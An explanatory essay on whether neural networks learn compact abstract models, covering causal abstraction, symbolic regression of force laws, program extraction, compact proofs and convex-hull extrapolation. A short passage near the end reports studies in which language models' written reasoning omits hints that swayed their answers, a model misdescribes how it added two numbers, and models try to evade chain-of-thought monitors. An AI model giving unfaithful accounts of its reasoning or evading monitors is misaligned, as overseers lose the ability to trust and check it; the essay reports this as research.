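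Suppose that it is Black's turn and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If the white disc is changed to black, there is nothing left to trap in that row, so the move is illegal unless Black can trap a disc along another line. A network that uses its representation of the board to choose moves should then stop predicting that move. Freeborn reports that the predictions shifted to the legal moves of the edited board, even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

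A list of remembered games could not contain those impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation. It therefore has a world model in the broad sense of an internal representation of the game's state. The evidence that it also has a compact rule is weaker. The network might apply a single rule for trapping discs everywhere, or it might have learned separate heuristics for different parts of the board, and we can't tell which from these edits. Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks with a different method, and their results are less favourable.

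### Matching a network to an algorithm

Changing one square at a time tests one variable. To test a whole algorithm, researchers first have to say what it means for a network to carry it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer with the idea of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the matching changes to the network's internal activity. In symbols, for every change i to the network that the translation covers,

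τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. If we change the network, run it and translate its activity with τ, we should get the same result as if we translate the change with ω and run the changed algorithm.

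One example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. It presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation in the first pair is the same as the relation in the second. The answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. Chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons so far haven't, and some researchers argued that neural networks could not generalize on such tasks. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second does, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

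If the objects come in two kinds, coded 0 and 1, a small network can do the same (this one is simpler than theirs):

d₁ = r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁), d₂ = r(x₃ − x₄) + r(x₄ − x₃),

y = r(d₁ − d₂) + r(d₂ − d₁).

Each d is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair, and y = 0 means yes. B₁ = 1 corresponds to d₁ = 0, and B₂ = 1 corresponds to d₂ = 0.

The swap test, or interchange intervention, runs the network on one input while replacing part of its activity with activity from another. For example, the right answer is yes for both 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and 1, 0, 0, 1, where both pairs differ. If the network runs on the first input with the value of d₁ from the second, it has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, so y = 1, which means no. The same swap in the algorithm gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so it also answers no. If d₁ had only carried the final answer, the swap would have changed nothing,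 because both inputs had the same answer. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for each variable, and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

The variables are rarely so easy to find in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues report that networks given standard training learned to generalize on this task, provided each object was input as a pattern across many units. But no group of units in the trained network matched B₁ or B₂. The researchers found the algorithm only after rotating the space of internal activity, which means looking at weighted sums of units instead of individual units. For example, if one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, p can be recovered by taking half their sum.

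### The triviality problem

Researchers may rotate the activity before looking for the algorithm, but allowing them to transform it in any way they like creates a serious problem. As Geiger and colleagues report it, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the task, provided the network is large enough and its layers roughly preserve the information they receive. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made similar arguments about physical systems and computation decades before, but many people thought that a causal definition would avoid this problem.

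A circuit for the two-pairs task could use different intermediate variables. D₁ represents whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, calculated directly from all four inputs. No part of the circuit represents whether the second pair matches, but it does exactly when D₁ = D₂. If we translate B₂ this way, the circuit counts as carrying out the original algorithm. However, some simple changes to the algorithm then correspond to strange changes in the circuit. Setting B₁ to 0, for example, requires fixing D₁ and also replacing the formula for D₂.

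The general theorem allows far more elaborate translations than this. Roughly speaking, if a layer preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently complex translation can recover the input and do the algorithm's calculations itself. A match then gives us very little information about how the network works. In practice such translations are hard to find. Sutter and colleagues knew they existed but could not get a many-layered network to learn them. This difficulty is somewhat reassuring for researchers who allow only rotations, but it doesn't justify that restriction.

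Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of carrying out an algorithm, but they deny that every algorithm a network carries out in this sense explains its behaviour. People want to use an explanation to predict what the network will do with inputs they haven't tried, so the translation has to work for those inputs too. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, what seemed to represent "same" in her mind represented at best "same face".

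Researchers can run the same check on networks by fitting a translation on one set of inputs and testing it on others. In one experiment, a language model had to decide whether a price lay between two numbers. Researchers tested whether the variables found inside the model still worked when the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Across several tasks, such variables helped predict how the model would behave on variants of the task.

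This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, though it replaces a yes-or-no question with one of degree.

Nobody has established a general limit on how complicated a translation may be, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right limit to vary between kinds of system and task. The clock network does well by their standard. Its translation consists of ten weighted sums and a short formula and works for all 12,769 pairs, so the translation itself is unlikely to be doing the addition.

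### Abstraction as parallel directions

Rotations and linear probes are useful only if networks tend to represent concepts as directions in the space of their activity. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a theory of when training produces such directions. The paper uses "abstraction" in a narrower, geometric sense taken from neuroscience.

Imagine a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Average its activity over the red squares, do the same for the red circles, and subtract. The result is an arrow, u_red, that points from "circle" to "square" among red things. The blue shapes give a second arrow, u_blue. The abstraction of shape is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

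α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

If the arrows are parallel, α is 1, and the network represents shape the same way whatever the colour. If they are at right angles, α is 0.

This has a direct effect on probes. Suppose that researchers train a linear probe to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and then try it on blue ones. Under mild assumptions its error rate is about

Φ(−α · ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

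where σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the blue arrow is four times as long as σ, the error is about 2 per cent for α = 1, 16 per cent for α = 0.5 and 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, for α = 0. Othello gives an extreme case. If the network represents only "mine" and "theirs", the arrow from white to black on Black's turn points the opposite way on White's turn. For the concept "black", α is then −1, and a probe trained on Black's turns would get the colours backwards on White's.

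For a simplified network without the bend, Yang and colleagues worked out exactly where α ends up:

α = (1 − √(νₓ · ν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓ · ν_y)).

νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y describes the training answers. Each is the strength of the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. If the training answers name shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1, however large νₓ is. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, α ends at only one third. So whether a network separates two concepts depends on its data and task as well as its design.

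The exact solution assumes that the last layer is always perfectly adjusted to the rest and that the data have a convenient symmetry. Real networks don't meet these assumptions exactly. In one image network that the researchers trained, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They also proved that the bend weakens abstraction, and found signs of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the bend made linear probes transfer better.

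Parallel arrows supply one part of an abstract model, a variable that leaves out detail and keeps its meaning across contexts, but they don't supply a rule for combining such variables. A network could represent mass and distance as perfectly consistent directions and still combine them in a way unrelated to gravity.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn takes a position between the critics and their opponents. He argues that deep networks often capture real regularities, but usually in local pieces with little to unify them. He calls this the "fractured understanding hypothesis".

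He explains unification with an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the other parts. Observations of Jupiter's moons, for instance, give us more confidence in what Newton's law implies about our Moon. Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins separate claims, so that evidence for one has no bearing on the rest. The clock network was monstrous while it was memorizing, since each stored answer was independent of the others, but after the jump one method accounted for all the answers.

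Freeborn thinks that most networks stay closer to the patchwork. A large network can fit its data in many ways, most of them not unified. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to find locally useful shortcuts before a general rule. Once the error is low, little in ordinary training pushes the network to reorganize what it has learned. In the clock network, weight decay provided that push, and the task had a simple rule that the network's design could express.

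Freeborn's example of learning without those advantages is arithmetic in language models. He cites Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who looked inside such models and found a "bag of heuristics", each useful for some range of numbers, rather than memorized sums or a general method. Freeborn expects such a patchwork to have recognizable symptoms. The network's internal variables will often fail to match the natural variables of the subject, and several factors may be mixed together so that researchers can't separate or reuse them. The network may rely on cues that hold only in the training data. A small change to the input may also cross a boundary between two facets of the fitted function, changing the network's behaviour even though nothing important in the world has changed.

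His standard for understanding is low. He trained a network on the values of a function at points in space. The function is zero on the surface of a ring, and the surface the network learned also had exactly one hole. He counts this as understanding a property of the ring, but any sufficiently close fit to the surface would have the hole too. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it is only about what networks often do, and he allows that some achieve more. It is more useful as a guide to what to check. A network that predicts well may have one rule or a hundred local ones, and the difference should appear when conditions change.

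Freeborn adds that much human understanding is fractured as well. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations because years of practice on Earth have given her a feel for how balls move. On the Moon she would probably miss, although she could still calculate correctly where the ball would land.

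## Models written out as equations, programs and proofs

The physicist can write down her equations for a colleague, even though she can't share her feel for how balls move. Similarly, researchers may be able to extract a compact rule from a network even if its internal workings are a patchwork of local rules, and a language model may be able to write one out. The abstract model would then be a formula, a program or a proof, which people could test without first working out what happens inside the network.

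### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of data or the outputs of a network. Ordinary curve-fitting adjusts the numbers in a formula that somebody has chosen, whereas symbolic regression also searches for the form of the formula. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method, which imitates evolution. A program assembles many formulas from building blocks such as variables, numbers, + and ×. It keeps those that fit well, alters them or swaps pieces between them, and repeats the process.

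A long enough formula can fit every data point, including the measurement errors, so the search has to weigh accuracy against length. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, explain how a program called PySR does this. It counts the symbols in each formula, keeps the most accurate formula of each length, and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = ln(error of the next shorter formula / error of this one) / (number of symbols added).

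For the five planets from Mercury to Jupiter, the one-symbol formula T = a predicts the period T from the distance a with an average error of 1.45 years. T = 2.28a has three symbols (the number, the multiplication sign and a), an average error of 0.91 years and a score of 0.23. T = a · √a, which is Kepler's law, has four symbols, an average error of about 0.0014 years and a score of about 6.5. Nearly all of the remaining error is for Jupiter, whose own mass Kepler's law leaves out. A longer formula could remove that error with a meaningless extra term, but even if four more symbols made the error ten times smaller, the score would be only 0.58.

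The search becomes impractical when there are many inputs. A formula with places for five variables can be filled in 32 ways if there are two variables to choose from, and in about 31 trillion ways if there are 500, not counting the choice of operations that join them. Symbolic regression on its own therefore can't handle the kinds of system that deep networks are good at predicting.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, found a way round this for some systems. Suppose that the true rule applies one function to each of 100 objects, adds up the results and applies another function to the total:

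z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + ... + g(x₁₀₀)).

If the search has to try a billion formulas to find f and a billion to find g, it has to try 10¹⁸ combinations to find them together. But if researchers first train a network with the same two parts, they can record each part's inputs and outputs, then search for f and g separately, which takes only two billion attempts.

### Force laws and dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which treat a system as a set of objects with links between them. For a group of particles, one part of the network takes the properties of two particles, such as their masses and positions, and outputs a list of numbers known as a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and another part turns the total into an acceleration. For particle j,

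message from k = φ(vⱼ, vₖ), acceleration = ψ(vⱼ, sum of messages),

where v stands for a particle's properties. Newton's mechanics has the same layout, with forces between pairs of particles that add up to a total force. But the researchers trained the network only on accelerations, so nothing in the data required the messages to be forces.

The training data came from simulations of four or eight particles under several different laws. Whether the messages came to represent forces depended on how many numbers each message contained. With 100 numbers, the messages were almost unrelated to the true forces. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, a weighted sum of the force's components accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in the messages. This rose to 99.3 per cent when each message was limited to two numbers. A force in two dimensions has two components, so a network limited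 to two numbers can send little other than the force or some mixture of its components.

Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered many of the laws. For the inverse-square force in three dimensions, it found

message ≈ m₂ · (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) / r³,

where Δx and Δy are distances along two axes and r is the full distance. Δx/r gives a direction, so Δx/r³ is a pull that weakens with the square of the distance. The numbers 0.021 and −0.077 only reflect the direction in which this message happened to measure the force. The formula needs only one mass because the mass of the particle being pulled cancels out of its acceleration, just as the planet's mass cancelled in the derivation of Kepler's law.

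The method did not always succeed, and it relied heavily on built-in assumptions. The researchers assumed that particles act on each other in pairs and that their effects add up, which are substantial parts of Newton's theory. The network and the search then found how the force depends on mass and distance. Tan and colleagues report that symbolic regression fails to find these forces when applied directly to the raw data. They also contrast the result with that of Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer lacked this built-in structure and, after training on orbits, gave different force laws for different samples.

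Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The trained network's messages contained only one informative number, and the search produced

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = the sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

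Here δᵢ is the excess density, the M's are masses, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the C's are fitted constants. Neighbours contribute more if they are heavier or closer. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula designed by hand.

To test extrapolation, they removed the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it, which had the same form as before. The formula was less accurate than the network on the halos used for training (average error 0.0811 versus 0.0634) but much more accurate on the denser halos (0.0892 versus 0.142).

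This is good evidence that writing a rule out can improve on the network it came from, but it comes from a single split of a single simulation. The errors within the range were also measured on the training examples, which favours a flexible network, so some of the network's decline may be ordinary overfitting. The formula is more like Kepler's law than Newton's because it summarizes a pattern, using seven constants that the researchers fitted to the data rather than derived from a theory of gravity.

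### What later work found

In 2026, Tan and colleagues again recovered force laws from graph networks. Their method removes unnecessary message components during training, so researchers no longer have to know in advance how many dimensions a force has. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) keeps the older approach and typically limits each message to one or two components, which makes the formula search much easier.

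Tan and colleagues also compared a network with formulas on the Lorenz system, a set of three short equations whose solutions are chaotic. They turned one simulated trajectory into high-dimensional data, trained a network on it and replaced the middle of the network with formulas. The network was more accurate on the training trajectory, but the formulas had a much lower average error on 200 new ones. The formulas were not the true Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own coordinates, so a formula can extrapolate better than a network without being the true law. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had learned "piecewise heuristics", as Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis would predict.

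Results in chemistry have been less tidy than in physics. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) extracted formulas from graph networks for three problems, including how strongly complicated molecules stick to metal surfaces. The most accurate set of formulas for that problem contained 1,912 coefficients and terms. A version with 801 had a somewhat larger error (0.27 electronvolts instead of 0.23), and the networks were generally more accurate than any of the formulas. Since even 801 terms are too many to take in at once, a further step prunes the formulas until chemists can read them. The number of terms kept is adjustable, and keeping fewer makes the formulas shorter but less accurate. The short versions can still help chemists form hypotheses. For a light-absorbing crystal, they suggested that the most extreme bond lengths and angles matter for the energy needed to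 excite an electron.

The largest network in this line of work is a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable values, or parameters. Tan and colleagues replaced parts of some of its 28 layers with formulas. To make the search for formulas work, they first had to compress each part's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8. Replacing parts of four layers made the model about 10 per cent faster but noticeably worse at predicting text, mostly because of the compression rather than the formulas. The 32 numbers are statistical mixtures of the model's activity with no known meaning, so the formulas save computing time but don't provide a theory of language.

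Symbolic distillation thus seems to work best where the subject follows a compact law and the researchers already know roughly how its parts fit together. Tan and colleagues similarly write that, without suitable constraints, a network may spread one relationship over several components, so that a formula for any one of them means little.

### Programs from trained networks

Formulas are an awkward way to express a procedure with steps and memory, for which a program is more natural. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns small trained networks into Python code. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory h after each item:

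hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), output yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test case right, then simplifies its weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged. Next it examines the values in the network's memory. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, these values formed four tight clusters, which can store two binary digits, in this case the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS replaces each cluster with a pair of digits, which turns f and g into small look-up tables, and finally looks for a short formula for each table.

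For addition, the tables amount to two rules. At each position, the program looks at three digits, the two input digits and the carried digit. It writes 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001 in binary), it starts from the right, where 1 and 1 give 0, carry 1. Next, 1, 0 and the carried 1 give 0, carry 1. Finally, 0, 0 and the carried 1 give 1, so the result is 100, or 4. The same rules apply at every position, so the program can add numbers far longer than any training example. The network itself stores its digits only approximately, so small errors could build up over a long number.

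MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had dropped tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so this score measures how often MIPS could extract a program that a network had already learned. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when the researchers gave it examples of inputs and outputs and asked for a program. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 Turbo was new in January 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

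MIPS determines which cluster stands for which digits by trying every assignment, so it would scale poorly to a bigger memory. There are 24 assignments for two binary digits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers. They first rewrite the entire network as an equivalent program in a simple language for describing transformers. This program is much too long to read because it tracks every path that information can take through the layers. They then delete or simplify parts of it, and count the result as faithful if it matches the network's answer on at least 90 per cent of inputs. The remaining programs are often short. One finds the majority symbol by comparing how often each symbol occurs, and another copies a sequence by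 finding the last place where the current symbol appeared.

They often found such programs in networks that also worked on inputs longer than any in training, but found none in networks that failed on longer inputs. Extrapolation does seem to go with having a compact rule, which supports the critics, but ordinary training can produce one, which counts against them. However, the rewriting step assumes that one standard operation in the network, which rescales activity between layers, is close to linear. This tends to be true of the networks that extrapolate, so the method may miss rules that the others do have.

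### Proofs about what a network does

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an understanding of how a network works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. This exhaustive check is itself a proof, but a very long one, and checking every input would be impractical for most networks.

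The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. On average, when a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives is multiplied by 3.44. The hardest case for 50 is a list that also has three 49s, where 50 still gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use facts like these to cover many lists at once, so it needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. That proof took about four million times less computation than the exhaustive check and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Another proof, which used more of the explanation, took 16 times less computation than the first but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent.

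The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. In a real network, the small unexplained effects mostly have no consequence, but the proof must allow for all of them combining to produce the wrong answer. These allowances grow with each successive part of the network. Some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent for the same networks.

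*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. This should also help with the triviality problem. If an elaborate translation itself performs the algorithm's computation, a proof that relies on the translation must include that computation, which will make the proof long.

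The size of network these methods can handle depends on how much researchers ask of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, sets a demanding standard, which is to work out a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One 10-parameter network finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers calculated that it should fail about once in 13,000 attempts, very close to the measured rate. The largest network they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

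They had also put a lot of work into a network with 432 parameters that locates the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Some of its 16 internal units keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one number left out. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, but they still couldn't fully explain the trained network. Most of its other units had too many connections to explain in this way, and the researchers hadn't learned enough to calculate its accuracy.

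For language models, the guarantees cover only parts of the model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate compact proofs automatically. Researchers previously had to write one by hand for each network and task. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives meaningful bounds within some single layers, but the errors are too large for useful guarantees about the whole model.

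Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study models with up to about two billion parameters, but ask a narrower question. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler network to stand in for one of its layers, then checking which of the simpler network's features are active. Ladner and Althoff calculate how far this stand-in can differ from the real layer for any input in a region around a given sentence. They have to work one layer at a time because the software for such proofs can't yet handle a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts something similar for attention and reports that its guarantees become looser as models get larger.

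### Laws written by language models

Researchers can give a language model data and ask it to write out the law as a formula, so they don't have to extract the formula from the model. But, as with the rocket trajectory, a correct answer may come from the model's training texts. For example, a model that returns T² = a³ for a table of orbits may have recognized the planets.

*LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems published in 2025, makes recall less useful in two ways. Some problems use a known law rearranged into an unfamiliar form, much as one might ask for a star's mass in terms of a planet's distance and period (M = a³/T²). Others add invented terms to scientific equations, so that the complete law appears in no textbook. The best system tested at the time found the right formula for 31.5 per cent of problems.

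*NewtonBench*, also from 2025, changes the laws of physics. Suppose that gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The derivation of Kepler's law would then give

T² = a⁴/M.

Under the altered law, a planet 4 astronomical units from a star like the Sun would have a period of 16 years instead of 8, so a model that applied Kepler's law from memory would be wrong by a factor of two. The models also have to choose their own experiments in a simulated world, which is closer to science than fitting a finished table. The strongest models discovered some of the altered laws, but their success fell sharply as the systems became more complicated or the measurements noisier. Giving the better models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, because they settled on a formula too early. These results are a year old, and newer models would probably score higher. The successes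 still show that recall can't account for everything, because the researchers had just made up the laws.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule. In the original format, which ARC-AGI-2 keeps, a solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. It has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games with no instructions, so the solver also has to discover the goal and the effects of its actions by playing. Scores depend on both the model and its harness, the software that controls, for instance, what the model sees and which notes it keeps between moves. Comparing two models therefore means little unless both used the same harness.

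A correct answer to a grid puzzle doesn't show whether the solver used a compact rule. Some systems have a language model write many candidate programs, run them on the examples and keep one that reproduces every example. People can then read the rule in the program that produced the answer. A model that outputs the grid directly may have used the same rule, or several cues that happened to agree on that grid.

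### Whether a model uses the rule it states

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

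The schoolbook method is a correct and general rule for addition, so the network had stated a good abstract model of addition, but it had not described how it did the sum. A likely reason is that it learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and separately learned to add by predicting the answers to sums.

The evidence about the network's real method is also limited, because the researchers traced the pathways through a stand-in network. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym could change many of the most active features in stand-ins of this kind. In their experiments on GPT-2, this substitution also altered the model's own next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time, so the stand-ins were not the only cause of the changes. Researchers can correct a stand-in to match the model exactly on one input, but this doesn't show that the same explanation is right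 for other inputs.

Fitting a formula to a model's answers can't show which method the model uses either. Tan and colleagues did this for a language model with about a billion parameters. For the addition of two three-digit numbers, the candidates included x₀ + x₁, but the search selected a longer formula with odd correction terms, which suggested that the model was mostly right but made systematic errors. For counting the 1s in a string of digits, the candidates didn't include the correct formula. Such formulas can reveal what a model gets wrong. But the schoolbook method and the one the Anthropic researchers found both give x₀ + x₁ when they work, so the answers alone can't distinguish them.

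Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, these written steps become part of the model's input and can help it reach its answer, but they can still leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39 per cent.

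But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* argued that the written steps are much more informative when a task is too hard to solve without them. This seems reasonable, because if a model needs to write down an intermediate result to continue, the text is at least part of how it reached the answer.

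For science, it often doesn't matter whether the model used the rule it wrote. If it writes a formula for a planet's orbital period, an astronomer can calculate with the formula and ignore the model. Faithfulness matters when people rely on the model's own predictions and expect them to be right in new conditions because of the stated rule.

People can accept a theorem that has a machine-checked proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A person or a model writes the mathematical argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The check does not depend on whether the author found the proof by insight, by trial and error or by copying, or on whether the author describes the search accurately.

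People still have to read what a machine-checked theorem claims, because the check doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended or that its premises are true of the world. For example, one could write a machine-checked proof that an inverse-square force leads to T² = a³/M for circular orbits, and an equally valid proof that an inverse-cube force leads to T² = a⁴/M. It would take observations of actual planets to choose between the two force laws.

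## What counts as extrapolation, and what networks do there

Marcus left the odd numbers out of training, and Cranmer and colleagues left out the densest halos, so it was clear which cases lay beyond the training examples. This is much harder to tell for a photograph made of thousands of numbers. Under one common definition, networks extrapolate almost every time anyone uses them, and usually do it well. If that definition is right, the critics' complaint about extrapolation is wrong.

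### The convex hull

The definition relies on the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. For points on a flat sheet, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the N training points,

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + ... + λ_N x_N,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. Predicting for a point in the hull counts as interpolation, and predicting for any other point counts as extrapolation. With one variable this is the everyday meaning. The hull of the Earth's and Jupiter's distances from the Sun runs from 1 to 5.2, so Mars is inside it and Neptune is outside.

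Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that above about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the convex hull of a dataset of realistic size. They concluded that networks must be extrapolating successfully, since networks do very well on new images, and that whether a case falls inside the hull is a poor guide to how accurate the prediction will be.

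Their main theoretical support is a theorem about N points picked at random from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull tends, as d grows, to

1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d.

For d = 100, 2⁵⁰/100 is about 10¹³, or ten trillion examples. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, supplied about a million training images for the tests, and each image has far more than 100 dimensions.

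The true requirement is much higher still. The theorem comes from Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988), and its threshold is for at least one of the N points to fall inside the hull of the others. That is much more likely than one particular new point falling inside the hull, because there are N chances for it to happen. A bound in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) implies that, even with 10¹⁴ points in 100 dimensions, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is in the hull of the rest.

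A short geometric argument bounds the chance that a single new point falls inside the hull. Each training point defines a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre of the big ball to that point. Together these N balls cover the hull. Each has at most half the radius of the big ball and therefore at most 1/2^d of its volume, so the hull fills at most N/2^d of the big ball. With 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions, this is less than one part in 10¹⁷. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), Pivovarov proved that the hull needs roughly d^(d/2) points to fill most of the ball, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. Correcting the mistake therefore strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

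The reason, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) also notes, is that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, a ball with 95 per cent of the radius contains 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.6 per cent. Random points in the ball therefore behave much like points on a circle, whose hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle. However many points there are, a new point on the circle lies outside that polygon unless it coincides with a corner.

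A point outside the hull needn't be unusual in any ordinary sense. Suppose there are 50,000 training cases, each consisting of 100 unrelated measurements. A new case falls outside the training range on any one measurement only if its value is the largest or smallest of all 50,001, which has a probability of 2/50,001. The chance that all 100 of its measurements are within their ranges is therefore about 99.6 per cent. The new case is still almost certain to be outside the hull, because the hull fills only a tiny part of the box formed by those ranges.

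### What happened with images

Balestriero and colleagues measured how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images, and found that the share fell exponentially as the number of dimensions rose. They tested handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small colour photographs (CIFAR) and ImageNet, using either a patch from the centre of each image or a blurred and shrunken copy, and increased its size step by step. The share was negligible well before they reached the full image. This happened even though neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which might have made real images fill their hull better than random points in a ball.

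They then looked at a network's internal activity instead of the pixels. The network, trained on ImageNet, turned each image into 512 numbers, from which they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. With 10 numbers, 92 per cent of the CIFAR test images were in the hull. With 20, 21 per cent were, and with 30, none were. For ImageNet the shares were 90, 26 and 1 per cent.

They also showed that a new point is no more likely to fall inside the hull when the data have only a few underlying degrees of freedom. One number specifies a position on a circle, but a new position is still outside the hull. They got the same result in simulations with a bent path through many dimensions. The likelihood depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be large even for a single curved path.

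The following example gives good reason to doubt the hull definition, which counts any point outside the convex hull of the training examples as extrapolation. If a network internally represents a quantity s between 0 and 1 by two numbers, s and s², then training examples at s = 0 and s = 1 become the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose hull is the straight line between them. The case s = 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0.25), which is not on that line. By the hull definition the network has to extrapolate, even though the underlying quantity, 0.5, lies between the training values 0 and 1.

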